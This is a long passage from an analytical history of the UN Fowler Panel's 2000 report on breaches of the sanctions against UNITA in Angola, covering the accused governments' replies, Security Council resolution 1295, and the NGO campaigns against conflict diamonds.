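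The Panel named Eyadéma as UNITA's main supplier of end-user certificates after Mobutu's fall. The Monitoring Mechanism's later work suggests that he supplied fewer than the Panel thought. Togolese officials admitted that their army chief of staff had signed one certificate in July 1997 and handed it to Karriça. A forensic examination showed that all 18 Togolese certificates found in Bulgaria were forgeries, and the Mechanism believed that the forgers had modelled them on the genuine one. The Mechanism still concluded that UNITA could not have operated as it did without the consent or complicity of the Togolese authorities.

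**Burkina Faso.** Besides protecting diamond deals in Ouagadougou, Compaoré agreed in February 1999 to help send UNITA three planeloads of diesel, according to Bandua. The Panel also thought it "highly likely", but did not prove, that Burkinabé authorities had passed on to UNITA arms that other countries had legally sold to Burkina Faso. Its members asked to inspect the airport at Bobo-Dioulasso, where they had heard that arms flights landed, and officials refused on the spot. The forensic examination later strengthened the case by showing that the Burkinabé certificates found in Romania were authentic, though the authorities had called them forgeries. The Mechanism believed that the arms bought with them had been diverted, but could not establish where.

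Rwanda had helped overthrow Mobutu, UNITA's ally, and was hostile to UNITA until August 1998. That month, Angolan, Zimbabwean and Namibian forces entered the war in the Congo, and two Rwandan battalions became trapped in the west of the country. Vice-President Paul Kagame asked Savimbi to let them retreat into UNITA's part of Angola, and Savimbi agreed. The Panel found that the Rwandan authorities afterwards let UNITA meet diamond buyers and arms brokers in Kigali and protected those who came.

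The Panel concluded that authorities "at the highest levels" in Burkina Faso and Rwanda had broken the diamond ban. They had set up meetings between UNITA and Antwerp dealers, protected the people involved, and helped them exchange stones for cash or arms. The finding fits even the narrow wording of the 1998 ban, because a courier who brought uncertified stones from Andulo to Ouagadougou or Kigali was importing them.

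**Côte d'Ivoire.** President Henri Konan Bédié had held money for Savimbi, and his government had given UNITA officials passports, some of them diplomatic. Diamond deals had also taken place there under protection, but the Panel had no clear evidence that they continued, and Ivorian authorities said they had stopped them. Savimbi later accused both Bédié and Eyadéma of stealing some of the money he had left with them. Bédié and Mobutu had lost power by the time the report came out. Eyadéma and Compaoré were still presidents, and their governments rejected the Panel's accusations.

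### Bulgaria and the arms exporters

The Panel's case against Bulgaria was weaker. The Panel concluded that most of the weapons UNITA had bought since at least 1997 came from Bulgaria, mainly because several witnesses said planes had flown military equipment in from there. Gil had seen the flights arrive from Bulgaria, and Bandua had checked the cargo against papers that often gave Bulgaria as the starting point. Bulgarian officials acknowledged issuing 19 permits for arms exports to Togo since the beginning of 1997. They also confirmed that 40 "Zairian" specialists had trained on anti-aircraft missiles at a Bulgarian academy in 1996. Bandua said the UNITA men who had trained abroad had posed as Zairians, though they spoke Portuguese, not French.

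None of this showed that Bulgarian officials knew they were arming UNITA, and Möllander told journalists that the Panel had no evidence of contact between the two. The Panel made the weaker claim that some suppliers, most notably Bulgaria, had sold arms with little or no regard for where they ended up. The Monitoring Mechanism went further in Bulgaria's favour, concluding that both the exporters and the officials who approved the sales had believed the Togolese certificates were authentic.

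Exporting governments could have caught forged end-user certificates by asking the supposed buyer. In 1996, a company called East-West Metals showed Ukrainian and Russian officials false certificates that appeared to come from Zambia. Both governments grew suspicious and stopped the sales. Russia investigated the matter itself before cancelling an order for anti-aircraft missiles. The Panel recommended that governments authenticate every end-user certificate.

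### Private dealers and weak controls

In South Africa the Panel found a great deal of smuggling but no government support for it. Planes left Lanseria airport near Johannesburg with flight plans for Zambia or the Congo and changed course for UNITA territory once in Zambian airspace. The Panel also received credible information that a South African named Piet Hand was mixing Angolan diamonds with the output of small licensed mines so that they could be exported legally as South African. Smugglers also half-polished the stones, which hid their origin and made them resemble local semi-processed ones.

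The findings on Angola's neighbours were less conclusive. UNITA officials smuggled diamonds through Namibia, apparently without the government's knowledge, although Namibia did not answer when the Panel sent it a list of suspects. The Panel could not confirm in detail the many reports of diamond smuggling through Zambia, but it was clear that individuals were bringing UNITA's diamonds out by that route. The Panel considered some of the allegations against Zambian officials credible and wanted further investigation.

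The Panel accused the Belgian government of failing to police the diamond market, not of helping UNITA. Belgium had no effective system for identifying imported diamonds, and virtually all suspect dealers could travel and trade freely. The government and the Diamond High Council, Antwerp's trade body, had set up a task force in 1999, but it had never met. Officials had spot-checked suspicious parcels without results. In the Panel's view, Antwerp's lax rules "facilitate and perhaps even encourage illegal trading activity". It thought the authorities had kept the rules loose largely because they feared traders would move to another city.

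The Panel separately criticised the Antwerp industry, writing that the trade knew who was dealing in UNITA's diamonds but had neither exposed nor punished them. It described Johnny Seber as one of UNITA's main contacts in Antwerp and David Zollman as a long-standing one. The Monitoring Mechanism later reported that Zollman had created the largest mining operation in UNITA's part of the Cuango valley before the sanctions covered diamonds. The Panel had weaker evidence about what he did after that. Several sources told it that he exported UNITA's stones through Namibia, but this information arrived shortly before its mandate ended, and it asked for further investigation.

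The Panel also blamed the Angolan government, which the sanctions were supposed to help. Angola's loose licensing let UNITA's diamonds into the official trade, and according to widespread reports, officials on both sides of the war privately sold diamonds they obtained. UNITA had also acquired significant amounts of fuel inside Angola, which the Panel attributed to poor controls and "outright corruption". It had captured a substantial part of its arsenal from government forces in battle.

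### De Beers's withdrawal

The Panel did not accuse De Beers of breaking the sanctions. It reported that the company had decided in 1999 to stop buying Angolan diamonds, except for the output of one mine that it was contractually bound to take. The Panel cited "substantial anecdotal evidence" that this withdrawal and the company's other precautions had made UNITA's diamonds harder to sell, raising UNITA's costs and lowering the price it could get.

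That is plausible, given how much of the world's rough De Beers bought, but the Panel gave no prices from before and after. The defectors described a similar change from about mid-1999, with UNITA paying more for supplies and finding it harder to arrange transport and sell its stones. But other things changed at about the same time. Gil said that far fewer planes came to Andulo after government forces seized one near Menongue in mid-1999, and a few months later UNITA lost Andulo itself. Fowler acknowledged that the loss of the airfields was fundamental. De Beers probably did make UNITA's position worse, but this evidence doesn't show by how much.

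Fowler told Möllander years later that he believed his talks with De Beers' management had led the company to withdraw. At the start of his mission, he had asked its chief executive in London whether he wanted to be "part of the solution, or remain part of the problem". He warned that he would hold De Beers publicly responsible if the Panel caught it trading in conflict diamonds. He had also told the company that campaigners were planning to turn the public against these diamonds, which gave it another reason to withdraw.

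If De Beers kept out of Angola, another buyer could take its place, and Human Rights Watch was concerned that an Israeli firm had done so by February 2000. UNITA would regain much of what it had lost once other dealers were willing to pay a good price.

### What the Panel recommended for diamonds

Recommendations 13 to 18 of the Panel's 39 deal with the diamond trade. They focus on dealers and markets, though the Panel proposed penalties for governments elsewhere.

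Under Recommendation 13, anyone who could not show that the rough diamonds he held had a legal origin would forfeit them, and could also lose other assets connected with them. This would have moved the burden of proof from the inspector to the dealer. The rule would have been harsh in 2000, when an honest dealer might not have known where his stones were mined.

In Recommendation 14, the Panel proposed penalties for people and companies that intentionally broke the diamond sanctions. They would lose their registration, go on an industry blacklist, and face criminal charges. The Panel wanted them barred from the diamond business worldwide, and suggested that countries with important diamond centres might also refuse them entry. Losing registration alone would have had little effect in Antwerp, where traders could legally work without registering.

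In Recommendation 15, the Panel proposed that Belgian officials and the Antwerp industry work out practical controls with the sanctions committee. To stop traders from moving elsewhere, it also wanted periodic checks in India, Israel, Britain and the United States. It had done little to establish how serious the problem was in those places. Human Rights Watch complained in April 2000 that the Panel had not examined Israel closely. A month earlier, Möllander had told journalists that the Panel had visited Israel and inspected its controls, which officials there called watertight, and that it had received no evidence of violations.

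In Recommendation 16, the Fowler Report proposed that countries with major diamond centres make it a crime to deal in undeclared rough diamonds. The proposal was aimed at grey markets such as Antwerp's, where dealers could sell stones they had smuggled past customs. Prosecutors would have to show only that nobody had declared the stones, not that UNITA had mined them.

In Recommendation 17, the Panel called for a conference of experts to design a system of controls on diamonds from the mine to the bourses, the exchanges where dealers trade them. It wanted the conference to find ways, with the help of a database of diamond characteristics, to spot stones that had entered a trading centre without a customs declaration. Fowler had suggested in June 1999 that every producing country should have to issue certificates, but the Panel did not say whether they should. Governments, companies and campaigners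 first met in Kimberley to discuss such controls in May 2000, two months after the report, though Möllander remembers the Kimberley Process as already under way when the Panel reported.

In Recommendation 18, the Panel said the diamond industry should find more effective ways to make its members obey the sanctions. The Panel left the methods to the industry, although it had just found that Antwerp's traders were unable or unwilling to police themselves.

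## Acting on the report: the accused governments and the Security Council

The Security Council debated the Fowler Report in public on 15 March 2000, one day after the UN distributed it. Council members spoke in the morning and most of the accused governments in the afternoon. According to the Council's record of the morning session, Fowler began by admitting that the sanctions had not worked well. He said many people he met while travelling had called him an idealist for thinking the Council had ever meant the sanctions to have a real effect. He asked members to act on the Panel's 39 recommendations, and said he suspected they would find it hardest to punish governments.

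### How the accused governments replied

Burkina Faso's representative complained that he had first seen the text the evening before, according to the record of the afternoon session, the UN Security Council's *4113th Meeting (Resumption 1)* (2000). By his account, the Panel's experts had proposed visiting on 13 December 1999, and his government had asked for January because its ministers would be at a summit in Togo. On 3 December the experts telephoned from Abidjan to say that they were coming anyway. In Burkina Faso they met only administrators, who could not answer their questions. The foreign minister later received them at length in Togo, but from there he could not grant their request to visit suspicious sites. The representative was therefore baffled by the Panel's claim that officials had refused on the spot to let it inspect the airport at Bobo-Dioulasso. His main objection was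 that the Panel had promised at least two sources for every claim, yet accused President Compaoré on the word of one defector, General Bandua.

Togo's representative compared the video of the defectors that Fowler had shown the Council in January to the Moscow show trials. He said the witnesses had joined the Angolan army and had every reason to repeat what it wanted. He also claimed that Savimbi's son Araujo Sakaita had been kidnapped from Togo at 19 and had not defected, and that a diplomat from the Angolan embassy in Lagos had then tried to seize Sakaita's 17-year-old brother. Fowler's reply that afternoon did not address the claim about Sakaita. Togo admitted only to sheltering Savimbi's family, and its representative said that children should not be held responsible for their fathers' actions.

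Rwanda's representative denied "very wild allegations" of military cooperation and diamond dealing. He said Rwandan troops had crossed Angola on their way home from the Congo, but that nobody had ever had contact with Savimbi or any UNITA official. The denial of contact is hard to believe, because the troops had retreated into UNITA's part of the country. The Monitoring Mechanism later concluded that the Rwandan army and UNITA had cooperated on the battlefield at least once, but this finding did not cover the diamond deals in Kigali.

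Bulgaria's representative said that his country had sold arms to Togo, which was under no embargo, and that the end-user certificates were genuine, but they later turned out to be forged. He also complained that governments which had answered the Panel fully fared worse than those which had told it little. This was a fair warning, because the Panel depended on governments for documents and could not compel them to provide any.

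Belgium supported the Panel's aims but disputed its facts. Its representative said that a government task force on diamonds had met five times since January, and that every importer and exporter had to register with the economics ministry's licensing department. He thought the Panel had mistaken jewellers for "grey" market dealers. His reply did not quite answer the Panel, since a dealer who bought and sold only within Antwerp was neither an importer nor an exporter.

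The South African representative welcomed the report, acknowledged that some South Africans had helped undermine the sanctions, and promised firm action against them. Zambia's representative congratulated the Panel and put off detailed comment until his government had studied the report.

Two Council members shared some of the accused governments' doubts. France's representative wanted exact dates so that the Council could tell whether events had happened before or after the relevant sanctions began. He also asked where some of the information came from, and whether the accused states had been able to respond before publication. Tunisia's representative would have preferred the Panel not to name heads of state, at least until it had "irrefutable evidence".

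### Which objections held up

The complaint about defectors weakened the claims about presidents most. The Panel required several credible sources before naming a leader, but, as Burkina Faso pointed out, it identified only one for Compaoré, Bandua. For President Eyadéma of Togo, it identified Bandua and Kallias, both defectors.

Fowler answered that the Panel had required more than one credible witness with direct personal knowledge, and had used the defectors to check evidence it already had. He did not identify the other witnesses. Some probably needed protection, and France's representative accepted that a public report could not name everyone, but outsiders had to trust that the Panel had followed its rule. The American representative, who spoke for the three countries observing the peace process, said that "our own information" largely corroborated the Panel's account of foreign help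 for UNITA, but he gave no details.

Togo's later admission that it had given UNITA an end-user certificate, and the forensic tests on the Burkinabé certificates, were better evidence than the defectors' testimony. They strengthened the case that both governments had helped supply arms, but did not confirm that either president took diamonds.

France and Togo were right that many of the Panel's claims lacked dates. Togo's representative asked whether Eyadéma was alleged to have received diamonds after June 1998, when the Council adopted the diamond ban. If he had received them earlier, the gift would not have broken the ban. But the arms embargo dated from September 1993, so the certificate that Togo gave UNITA in 1997 helped to break the sanctions whether or not anyone had paid for it.

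Nobody denied that governments had seen the text late. Fowler said he had met the governments concerned before publication and given them a general idea of the likely findings. He said he had given no details, which he had not known himself until two weeks before the debate. Two weeks was probably long enough to send each government the paragraphs about itself. Fowler apologised for the press leaks and said they contained significant inaccuracies. The leaks were unfair to the governments but did not affect whether the findings were true.

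The complaint that governments had no hearing was only partly right. The Panel had visited Burkina Faso, Togo, Rwanda, Bulgaria and Belgium and asked questions there. Before the debate, Uganda sent the Council a record of the Panel's questions and Uganda's answers. But these governments could not reply to the specific charges before the report became public.

Gabon had a stronger case, which its representative made in April, according to the UN Security Council's *4129th Meeting (Resumption 1)* (2000). The Panel had accused Gabon of delivering 150,000 litres of fuel to UNITA but had never visited the country. The Monitoring Mechanism, which took over the investigation, agreed to let the people and governments concerned reply to its allegations, which suggests that the critics' objections had some merit.

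Burkina Faso's representative also objected that the Panel had concentrated on three French-speaking African countries far from the war. This was a weak charge of bias, since the Panel had criticised Bulgaria, South Africa and even the Angolan government. But France's representative was right that the Panel had written little about diamond markets outside Antwerp.

### The proposal to punish governments

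The Panel's boldest proposal was for the Council to impose secondary sanctions on governments and leaders who had deliberately broken the UNITA sanctions. Secondary sanctions penalize third parties that help a sanctioned party evade sanctions.

The Panel suggested a three-year ban on arms sales to any country that broke the arms embargo. Togo, which had taken a share of the arms it imported for UNITA, could then have lost its legal purchases as well. If a government let UNITA officials travel, the Panel proposed that other states require visas from that country's nationals and withdraw those nationals' special travel privileges. It also wanted the UN and other intergovernmental organisations to stop holding conferences in offending countries and to keep those countries out of senior posts.

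Namibia's representative said it was "imperative" to punish the governments and leaders who had sustained UNITA. Peter Hain, the British minister for Africa, wanted a series of mandatory resolutions and said the Council's credibility was at stake. The argument for penalties was that Savimbi could pay friendly presidents in diamonds, and the Council had so far given them little reason to refuse.

France's representative doubted that sanctions on third states would work, and worried about multiplying sanctions regimes. He proposed that the sanctions committee question Möllander, hear the accused governments and report to the Council before it decided anything. Mali supported him. Nobody in the debate raised the unfairness of the visa rule, which would have affected ordinary travellers from Burkina Faso or Togo who had no say in what their presidents did for Savimbi.

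### What resolution 1295 required and what it postponed

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1295 (2000)* on 18 April 2000 by fifteen votes to none, with Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, in the chair. Angola's foreign minister said that the draft contained more than 80 percent of the Panel's recommendations. The resolution covered most of the Panel's subjects, but in much weaker language. In it, the Council mostly "invites", "encourages" or "calls upon" states to act. It "decides" only once in 33 paragraphs, to remain seized of the matter, which means keeping it on the agenda. The Council added no new ban on UNITA's trade, but the older bans stayed binding, and it reminded states that breaking them violated the UN Charter.

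The Council greatly weakened the Panel's proposals on diamonds. The Panel had proposed forfeiture and criminal charges, but the Council only encouraged countries with diamond markets to impose "significant penalties" for possessing rough diamonds imported in breach of the 1998 ban. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the stones came from Angola without a certificate, which was the hardest thing to prove about a diamond in Antwerp.

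The Council also welcomed the Panel's proposal for a meeting of experts to devise controls on diamonds "from their point of origin to the bourses". It asked the experts to avoid harming the legitimate trade, and noted South Africa's plan to host a relevant conference that year. Canada offered to sponsor the experts' meeting. The Council did not say whether every producing country should issue certificates, or whether importers should refuse stones without them. It described the controls only as a way to enforce the ban on UNITA's diamonds, although the Dutch representative had pointed out in March that resources were also funding wars in Sierra Leone and the Congo.

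The Council postponed the decision on punishing governments. It said it was ready to consider "appropriate action" against states it found to have violated the sanctions, and set 18 November 2000 as the deadline for an initial decision. By the same date it would also consider further measures against UNITA under Article 41 of the Charter, which covers measures short of armed force (United Nations, 2000).

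To prepare for those decisions, the Council created the Monitoring Mechanism, a group of up to five experts. They had six months to follow up the Panel's leads and had to submit a written report by 18 October. Ukraine's representative called the resolution a "very clear forewarning" to states that broke the sanctions. The resolution also spared Council members a vote on the accusations in April.

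Bulgaria, one of the accused governments, wanted nobody from the countries named in the report on the follow-up team and doubted that former Panel members should take part. Rwanda, also accused, objected to Zimbabwe in particular because the two countries were on opposite sides of the war in the Congo. The team, led by Juan Larraín of Chile, included no former Panel members, but one member, James Manzou, was Zimbabwean.

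### Why no government paid a penalty

The Mechanism submitted an interim report on 18 October 2000, but its final report is dated 21 December, more than a month after the Council's deadline. The Council never imposed sanctions on Togo, Burkina Faso, Rwanda or any other state for helping UNITA.

Togo even kept the diplomatic honours that the Panel had wanted to deny offenders. In July 2000, the Organization of African Unity (OAU) held its summit in Lomé, the Togolese capital, and Eyadéma became its chairman. The following year, the OAU expressed satisfaction with the Mechanism's work and urged its members to comply strictly with the sanctions on UNITA.

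The Council did punish Liberia for supporting the rebels in Sierra Leone. In March 2001 it voted to ban imports of Liberian rough diamonds and travel by senior Liberian officials. But Liberia was still helping an active rebellion, whereas the clearest evidence against Togo concerned 1997. By late 2000 UNITA had lost most of its conventional army, and the case against Bulgaria had weakened. Togo and Burkina Faso had also begun to cooperate, at least on paper. These differences probably explain much of the Council's restraint toward the governments accused of helping UNITA, though it may also have found one government easier to sanction than several at once.

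The Council kept renewing the Mechanism and later reduced it to two experts, according to UN News' *Security Council asks UNITA sanctions panel for action plan on future work*.

### What governments did without a penalty

Belgium had started to change its controls before the debate, announcing new measures on 3 March 2000. In April its representative reported that the task force had met seven times. Customs had tightened its checks, and the courts were investigating people suspected of illegal trading. The government was also considering a law that would let it prosecute diamond crimes committed abroad, such as a Belgian's purchase of UNITA's stones in Ouagadougou. The Diamond High Council had agreed to pass information about criminals to the judicial authorities.

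Some of Belgium's claims were weaker than they sounded. In March, the Belgian representative said that a recent meeting had decided to create a second working group of officials and the Diamond High Council, but in April he said that a group with the same members and purpose had first met in September 1999. He also reported that the experts who inspected parcels in Antwerp had not been involved in any known embezzlement since the sanctions began, which could mean either that they were honest or that they had not been caught.

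The main difficulty, as Belgium's representative acknowledged, was establishing where a diamond came from, and Belgium could do little about it. Traders handled hundreds of millions of small diamonds a year, and specialists considered it almost impossible to identify a stone's origin with certainty by examining it. Even an expert who could name the mine could not tell when the stone had been dug up, and the mine might have passed from the government to Savimbi in the meantime. Inspectors in Antwerp therefore needed reliable documents from Africa.

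Working with the Diamond High Council, Angola had begun issuing redesigned certificates that officials could check against other records of the same parcel of diamonds. This made forgery riskier, but UNITA's stones could still enter the official trade or leave through Zambia.

Several accused governments set up inquiries, including Togo and Burkina Faso on 22 March, a week after the debate. The inquiries had a mixed effect on UNITA. In May, Togo ordered the expulsion of 56 Angolans. The Monitoring Mechanism told the UN Security Council in December that Togolese officials had given three accounts of what happened next: they had expelled the Angolans to Ghana and Benin, they had left them at the border, or they had handed out the orders and relied on people to leave by themselves. Two of the 56 did not exist, and several were children, whom the travel sanctions did not cover. The Mechanism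 thought that others had probably never left, and found that the telephone number of one senior UNITA official in Lomé still worked.

Burkina Faso banned all Angolans from its territory except those on official missions. The ban probably missed UNITA's senior officials, who generally travelled on other countries' passports. The government reported that it could not find the officials the Mechanism had named, but the Mechanism believed they were still in the country.

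Most countries had formally closed UNITA's offices by the end of 2000, but the movement often reopened them as non-profit organisations. In Belgium, UNITA's representative was honorary president of a cultural association and worked from its office. Governments found such groups hard to close because many national constitutions protected freedom of association. Some UNITA officials had also acquired European nationality, and the resolution did not oblige states to refuse entry to their own citizens.

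The Mechanism nonetheless credited the "name and shame" campaign with making UNITA's old allies and suppliers more cautious, and thought that UNITA had somewhat less room to operate abroad than the Panel had described.

### Whether the sanctions cut UNITA's diamond income

Available estimates suggest that UNITA's diamond income fell most sharply before the ban could have had much effect. It dropped from an estimated US$600 million or more in 1997 to about US$200 million in 1998, after UNITA had handed over its main mines, and the ban covered only the second half of 1998. Estimates for 1999 range from US$150 million to at least US$300 million, so UNITA may have earned as much in the first full year under the ban as in the year before.

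These figures are too rough for small changes to mean much. They also measure the value of the stones rather than what UNITA could buy with them. If dealers paid less because of the risk, and arms brokers and pilots charged more for the same reason, UNITA could buy fewer weapons with the same diamonds. The defectors had described such a change from mid-1999.

In an offensive that began in September 1999, the army captured more of UNITA's diamond mines, around Mungo, Nharea and the Kwanza River. It also took UNITA's base at Andulo, where foreign buyers had been able to land safely. UNITA now had to do almost all its business abroad. According to the Mechanism, much of the diamond dealing had already moved from Lomé to Ouagadougou after the beginning of 1999. The sanctions made meeting buyers abroad riskier, but UNITA would have depended less on such meetings if it had kept Andulo.

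### How much the sanctions weakened UNITA's army

At the meeting in April 2000, Tunisia's representative said that the sanctions had proved effective, while Bangladesh's said there was "no doubt" that they had not been working. Bangladesh was clearly right about the years before 1999. Savimbi had rebuilt a defeated army under an arms embargo that had been in force since September 1993. The Mechanism wrote that by 1998 he was "better and more heavily armed than ever before".

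The embargo's effect is harder to judge after January 1999, when Fowler began pressing governments to enforce the bans, because the military situation changed so quickly. That October, UNITA lost its command and communications centre at Andulo, along with the airfield through which it received most of its arms. The Mechanism concluded that the government's offensive had destroyed most of UNITA's capacity for conventional war. UNITA's imports of weapons and fuel fell sharply afterwards, but not necessarily because the embargo had started to work. UNITA was now a guerrilla force with few tanks or trucks left, and it had little use for much of what it used to buy. The supplies that still came from Zambia were often carried across the border on foot.

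The sanctions may have helped the army to win by leaving UNITA with less fuel and fewer weapons when the offensive began. The best evidence comes from Zimbabwe's representative, who told the Council that a regional information centre in Harare had shared details of suspicious flights, and that neighbouring governments had used its procedures to intercept some of the cargo planes that supplied UNITA. He also asked for money to revive the system, so it had evidently lapsed. Neither he nor the Mechanism estimated how much the lost flights had weakened UNITA's defences.

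The sanctions probably mattered more in preventing another recovery. After his defeats in 1994, Savimbi had used the peace process, his diamonds and the help of President Mobutu of Zaire to rearm. After 1999 he still had diamonds to sell, but Mobutu was gone, and his remaining allies knew that UN investigators were asking about their airports and paperwork. The army was also pursuing his forces across the country, and they had no long truce in which to rebuild. Even without sanctions, he would have found it much harder to recover as he had in the 1990s.

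In the March debate, Hain had predicted that without Savimbi "the war would end soon". Government troops killed Savimbi on 22 February 2002, and on 4 April the army and UNITA's surviving commanders signed a ceasefire. This quick end to the fighting suggests that his death mattered more at the end than any shortage of money or arms, though a stronger UNITA might have fought on under someone else. The Council lifted its last sanctions on UNITA that December, less than a month before the certification scheme took effect.

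## Putting pressure on the diamond industry: the campaigns of 1998 to 2000

Charmian Gooch, Simon Taylor and Patrick Alley founded Global Witness, the London group that did most to make diamonds a public scandal, in 1993. They had a rented office and a computer from a skip. *How a little band of London activists forced the diamond trade* (Braid and Castle, 2000) reports that at one stage they could not raise £10 a day shaking tins outside London tube stations. In November 1999 the group had a staff of six (Michelle, 1999, *Global Witness Is Watching*). De Beers's sales that year were US$5.24 billion (Cowell, 2000, *De Beers Tries to Ensure*).

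The founders started with Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge were paying for their war by selling timber to Thailand. They documented the trade, gave their evidence to governments and lobbied. Thailand closed the border to logs in 1995, and the group took credit. It then took much the same approach to Angola's diamonds, though in this case many of the final buyers were couples buying engagement rings.

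### *A Rough Trade*

Global Witness published *A Rough Trade* in December 1998, five months after the UN ban on UNITA's diamonds took effect. Much of its evidence against De Beers came from the company's own statements. Global Witness printed what the chairman had told shareholders each year opposite a chronology of the war. In the annual report for 1996, he wrote that De Beers's purchases on the open market had reached record levels, largely because Angola was producing more. UNITA mined about 70 percent of Angola's diamonds that year. Global Witness also quoted a De Beers buyer in Antwerp, who said in a 1992 television documentary that he bought US$3 million to US$5 million of Angolan stones in an average week.

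De Beers could hardly dispute its own annual reports, but they did not show that it had dealt with UNITA directly, and the company maintained that it never had. Alex Yearsley of Global Witness later told Espelund (2002), in *Blood Out of a Stone*, that the group had witnesses who did not work for De Beers but had bought stones from UNITA that ended up with the company. The group had kept its sources in the trade anonymous for their safety, so readers could check the annual reports but not the interviews. Because the purchases had been legal at the time, Global Witness made a moral charge, that De Beers had put the price of diamonds ahead of Angolan lives.

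Global Witness probably overestimated Angolan diamonds' share of De Beers's sales. It put the share at about 20 percent in 1996 and 1997, and asked what the company could have mixed the stones with to make them unrecognisable. But an article from *The Economist*, which Global Witness also quoted, put De Beers's spending on Angolan stones at about US$520 million a year, equal to 11 percent of the company's 1996 sales. The question about mixing was still a good one at 11 percent.

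Global Witness accused Belgium of failing in its duty to the UN. By early December 1998, the Belgian government had not told the sanctions committee how it was applying the ban, and neither had Israel. The inspectors in Antwerp were generalists who let through Angolan parcels that dealers had declared as coming from other countries. They also accepted Angolan certificates with varying official stamps and no printed name under the signature. Angola was to blame for the sloppy certificates, but Global Witness thought Belgium had an incentive to tolerate them because the diamond trade was important to its economy.

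The group's best fieldwork was in Zambia, which had virtually no diamond production of its own. A senior official told the investigators that "basically all diamonds here are Angolan." A government certificate costing about US$100 let a buyer possess and export gemstones for a year. He could then hire a guide and walk into Angola, a trip of up to two weeks, or buy stones in a Zambian town such as Mongu, where one company advertised for diamonds with leaflets at a petrol station. Some sellers would exchange a small diamond for a couple of pairs of trousers. Zambia's Geological Survey valued the stones, usually too low, to reduce the exporter's tax. The mines ministry and customs then approved the export.

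Global Witness thought that this trade had shrunk during 1998 and that most of it was small-scale. Even so, the trade showed that smugglers could get genuine papers from Zambian officials and did not need to forge them.

The group therefore asked the Security Council to require a certificate of origin for every diamond traded, six months before Fowler suggested something similar. It wanted importing countries to refuse diamonds without proof that they did not come from combatants. It asked De Beers to report anyone who offered it Angolan stones, and to expel any sightholder who dealt in UNITA diamonds. It also wanted traders who broke the ban to lose their stones and pay heavy fines, with the money going towards rebuilding Angola.

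Andrew Bone, De Beers's public affairs manager, told Espelund that it was "a good report, but biased and not well informed". He complained that it blamed the industry as if Savimbi had nothing to do with the war. In January 1999 Global Witness gave its first informal briefing at the Security Council.

### Taking the issue to consumers

Yearsley called the group's meeting with De Beers "unsatisfactory", according to *The Fight Over ‘Dirty Diamonds’*, an article in the American jewellery trade magazine JCK. Global Witness then recruited Medico International of Germany and two Dutch organisations, Novib and the Netherlands Institute for Southern Africa. On 3 October 1999 they launched a consumer campaign called Fatal Transactions.

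The campaigners had little money for advertising, so they tried to reach the public through journalists. They sent fashion editors a fake diamond ring with a card that called the diamond trade "a lethal dinosaur that places profits over people". The launch statement, Fatal Transactions' *Africa* (1999), encouraged the public to ask companies such as De Beers what they would do to keep conflict diamonds off the market, and gave telephone numbers for De Beers's promotion service and two trade associations. The question was awkward for jewellers, who usually did not know where their stones had been mined.

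The organisers wrote that the campaign was "not anti-diamond" but "anti-war", and praised what diamonds had done for Botswana, Namibia and South Africa. That distinction could easily get lost in a news report. On the day of the launch, Standley (1999) reported for the BBC in *Diamonds Targeted by Peace Campaign* that campaigners were urging people not to buy diamonds from African countries where the stones had funded wars.

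Yearsley said the campaign had brought more change in three weeks than Global Witness had seen in a year of work on the issue. The New York Post ran a story headlined "Dirty Diamonds" with a picture of a four-year-old boy from Sierra Leone who had lost his arms. De Beers's American advertising agency sent 10,000 jewellers a fact sheet on handling bad publicity.

### The report on Sierra Leone

The boy was a victim of the Revolutionary United Front (RUF), a rebel army that sold diamonds and cut off the hands and feet of civilians. In January 2000, the coalition Partnership Africa Canada published *The Heart of the Matter*, a study of Sierra Leone's diamonds (Smillie, Gberie and Hazleton, 2000). The researchers had spent most of 1999 interviewing officials, miners, dealers and smugglers, but their most damaging evidence came from official statistics. They compared the quantities of diamonds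 that three West African countries could produce or had exported with the imports from those countries recorded by the Diamond High Council in Antwerp.

| Country | Production or exports | Belgium's recorded imports |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 8,500 carats exported in 1998 | 770,000 carats |
| Liberia | Capacity of 100,000 to 150,000 carats a year | Over 6 million carats a year, 1994 to 1998 |
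| Côte d'Ivoire | Diamond industry closed in the mid-1980s | Over 1.5 million carats a year, 1995 to 1997 |

Representative Cynthia McKinney read these numbers out at a congressional hearing that May. They clearly showed that something was badly wrong, but not how many stones the RUF sold. Sierra Leone had produced only about two million carats a year at its peak, so most of the "Liberian" diamonds must have come from somewhere else. Smillie and colleagues had heard of stones from as far away as Angola and Russia. Antwerp recorded only provenance, and a dealer could apparently name Liberia without anyone objecting.

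Smillie and colleagues wrote that it was "virtually inconceivable" that De Beers was not buying smuggled Sierra Leonean stones, since it had a trading company in Liberia and a buying office in Guinea. They inferred this from the company's position in the market, and De Beers denied it. Yet the researchers also wanted De Beers to open an office in Freetown, Sierra Leone's capital, because a large legal buyer there might draw stones away from the smugglers. They wanted the Belgian government to take over inspections from the Diamond High Council, and the Security Council to ban diamonds from Liberia and Côte d'Ivoire. They also proposed a permanent commission under the UN to set standards for the whole trade.

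They also proposed expanding the consumer campaign and supplied slogans for it, such as "Diamonds are a guerrilla's best friend". They cited as a precedent the British campaign against sugar grown by slaves, which they credited with helping to end the slave trade.

On 3 February CNN broadcast *Cry Freetown*, a documentary about the RUF's victims. The Fowler Report came out in March, and British troops went into Sierra Leone in May. Yearsley told Braid and Castle that a "potent mix of paras, diamonds and people left without limbs" had finally made the public see how serious the issue was.

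### Why a few stones could damage the whole trade

Diamond rings have almost no practical use. People buy them for what they mean, and De Beers was spending close to US$200 million a year on advertising to maintain that meaning. "With diamonds, image is everything," said Ben Jackson of Action for Southern Africa, another British campaign group. He thought diamonds were vulnerable in the same way as fur, which many people had stopped buying after campaigners changed what wearing it meant.

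Diamonds were also vulnerable because neither shoppers nor jewellers could distinguish a polished stone from Sierra Leone from one mined in Botswana. The trade group Jewelers of America admitted that its members had no way to verify where a diamond came from. The Congressional Research Service's *Diamonds and Conflict* explains that the industry worried that consumers who knew about conflict diamonds but could not identify them would start to avoid all diamonds. A producer whose mines had no link to conflict could therefore lose customers because of what the RUF did.

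### How many diamonds were conflict diamonds?

In late 1999 De Beers estimated that conflict diamonds made up about 1.5 percent of world supply by value. It counted only UNITA's sales, which it put at US$100 million, on the grounds that Sierra Leone, Liberia and Congo had ceasefires. It later settled on 3.7 percent, which the industry usually rounded to 4. Some campaigners gave much higher figures. Global Witness claimed that 20 percent of the diamond jewellery on sale had passed through the hands of combatants, and Smillie writes in *The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme for Rough Diamonds* that conflict diamonds reached as much as 15 percent of annual production in the late 1990s.

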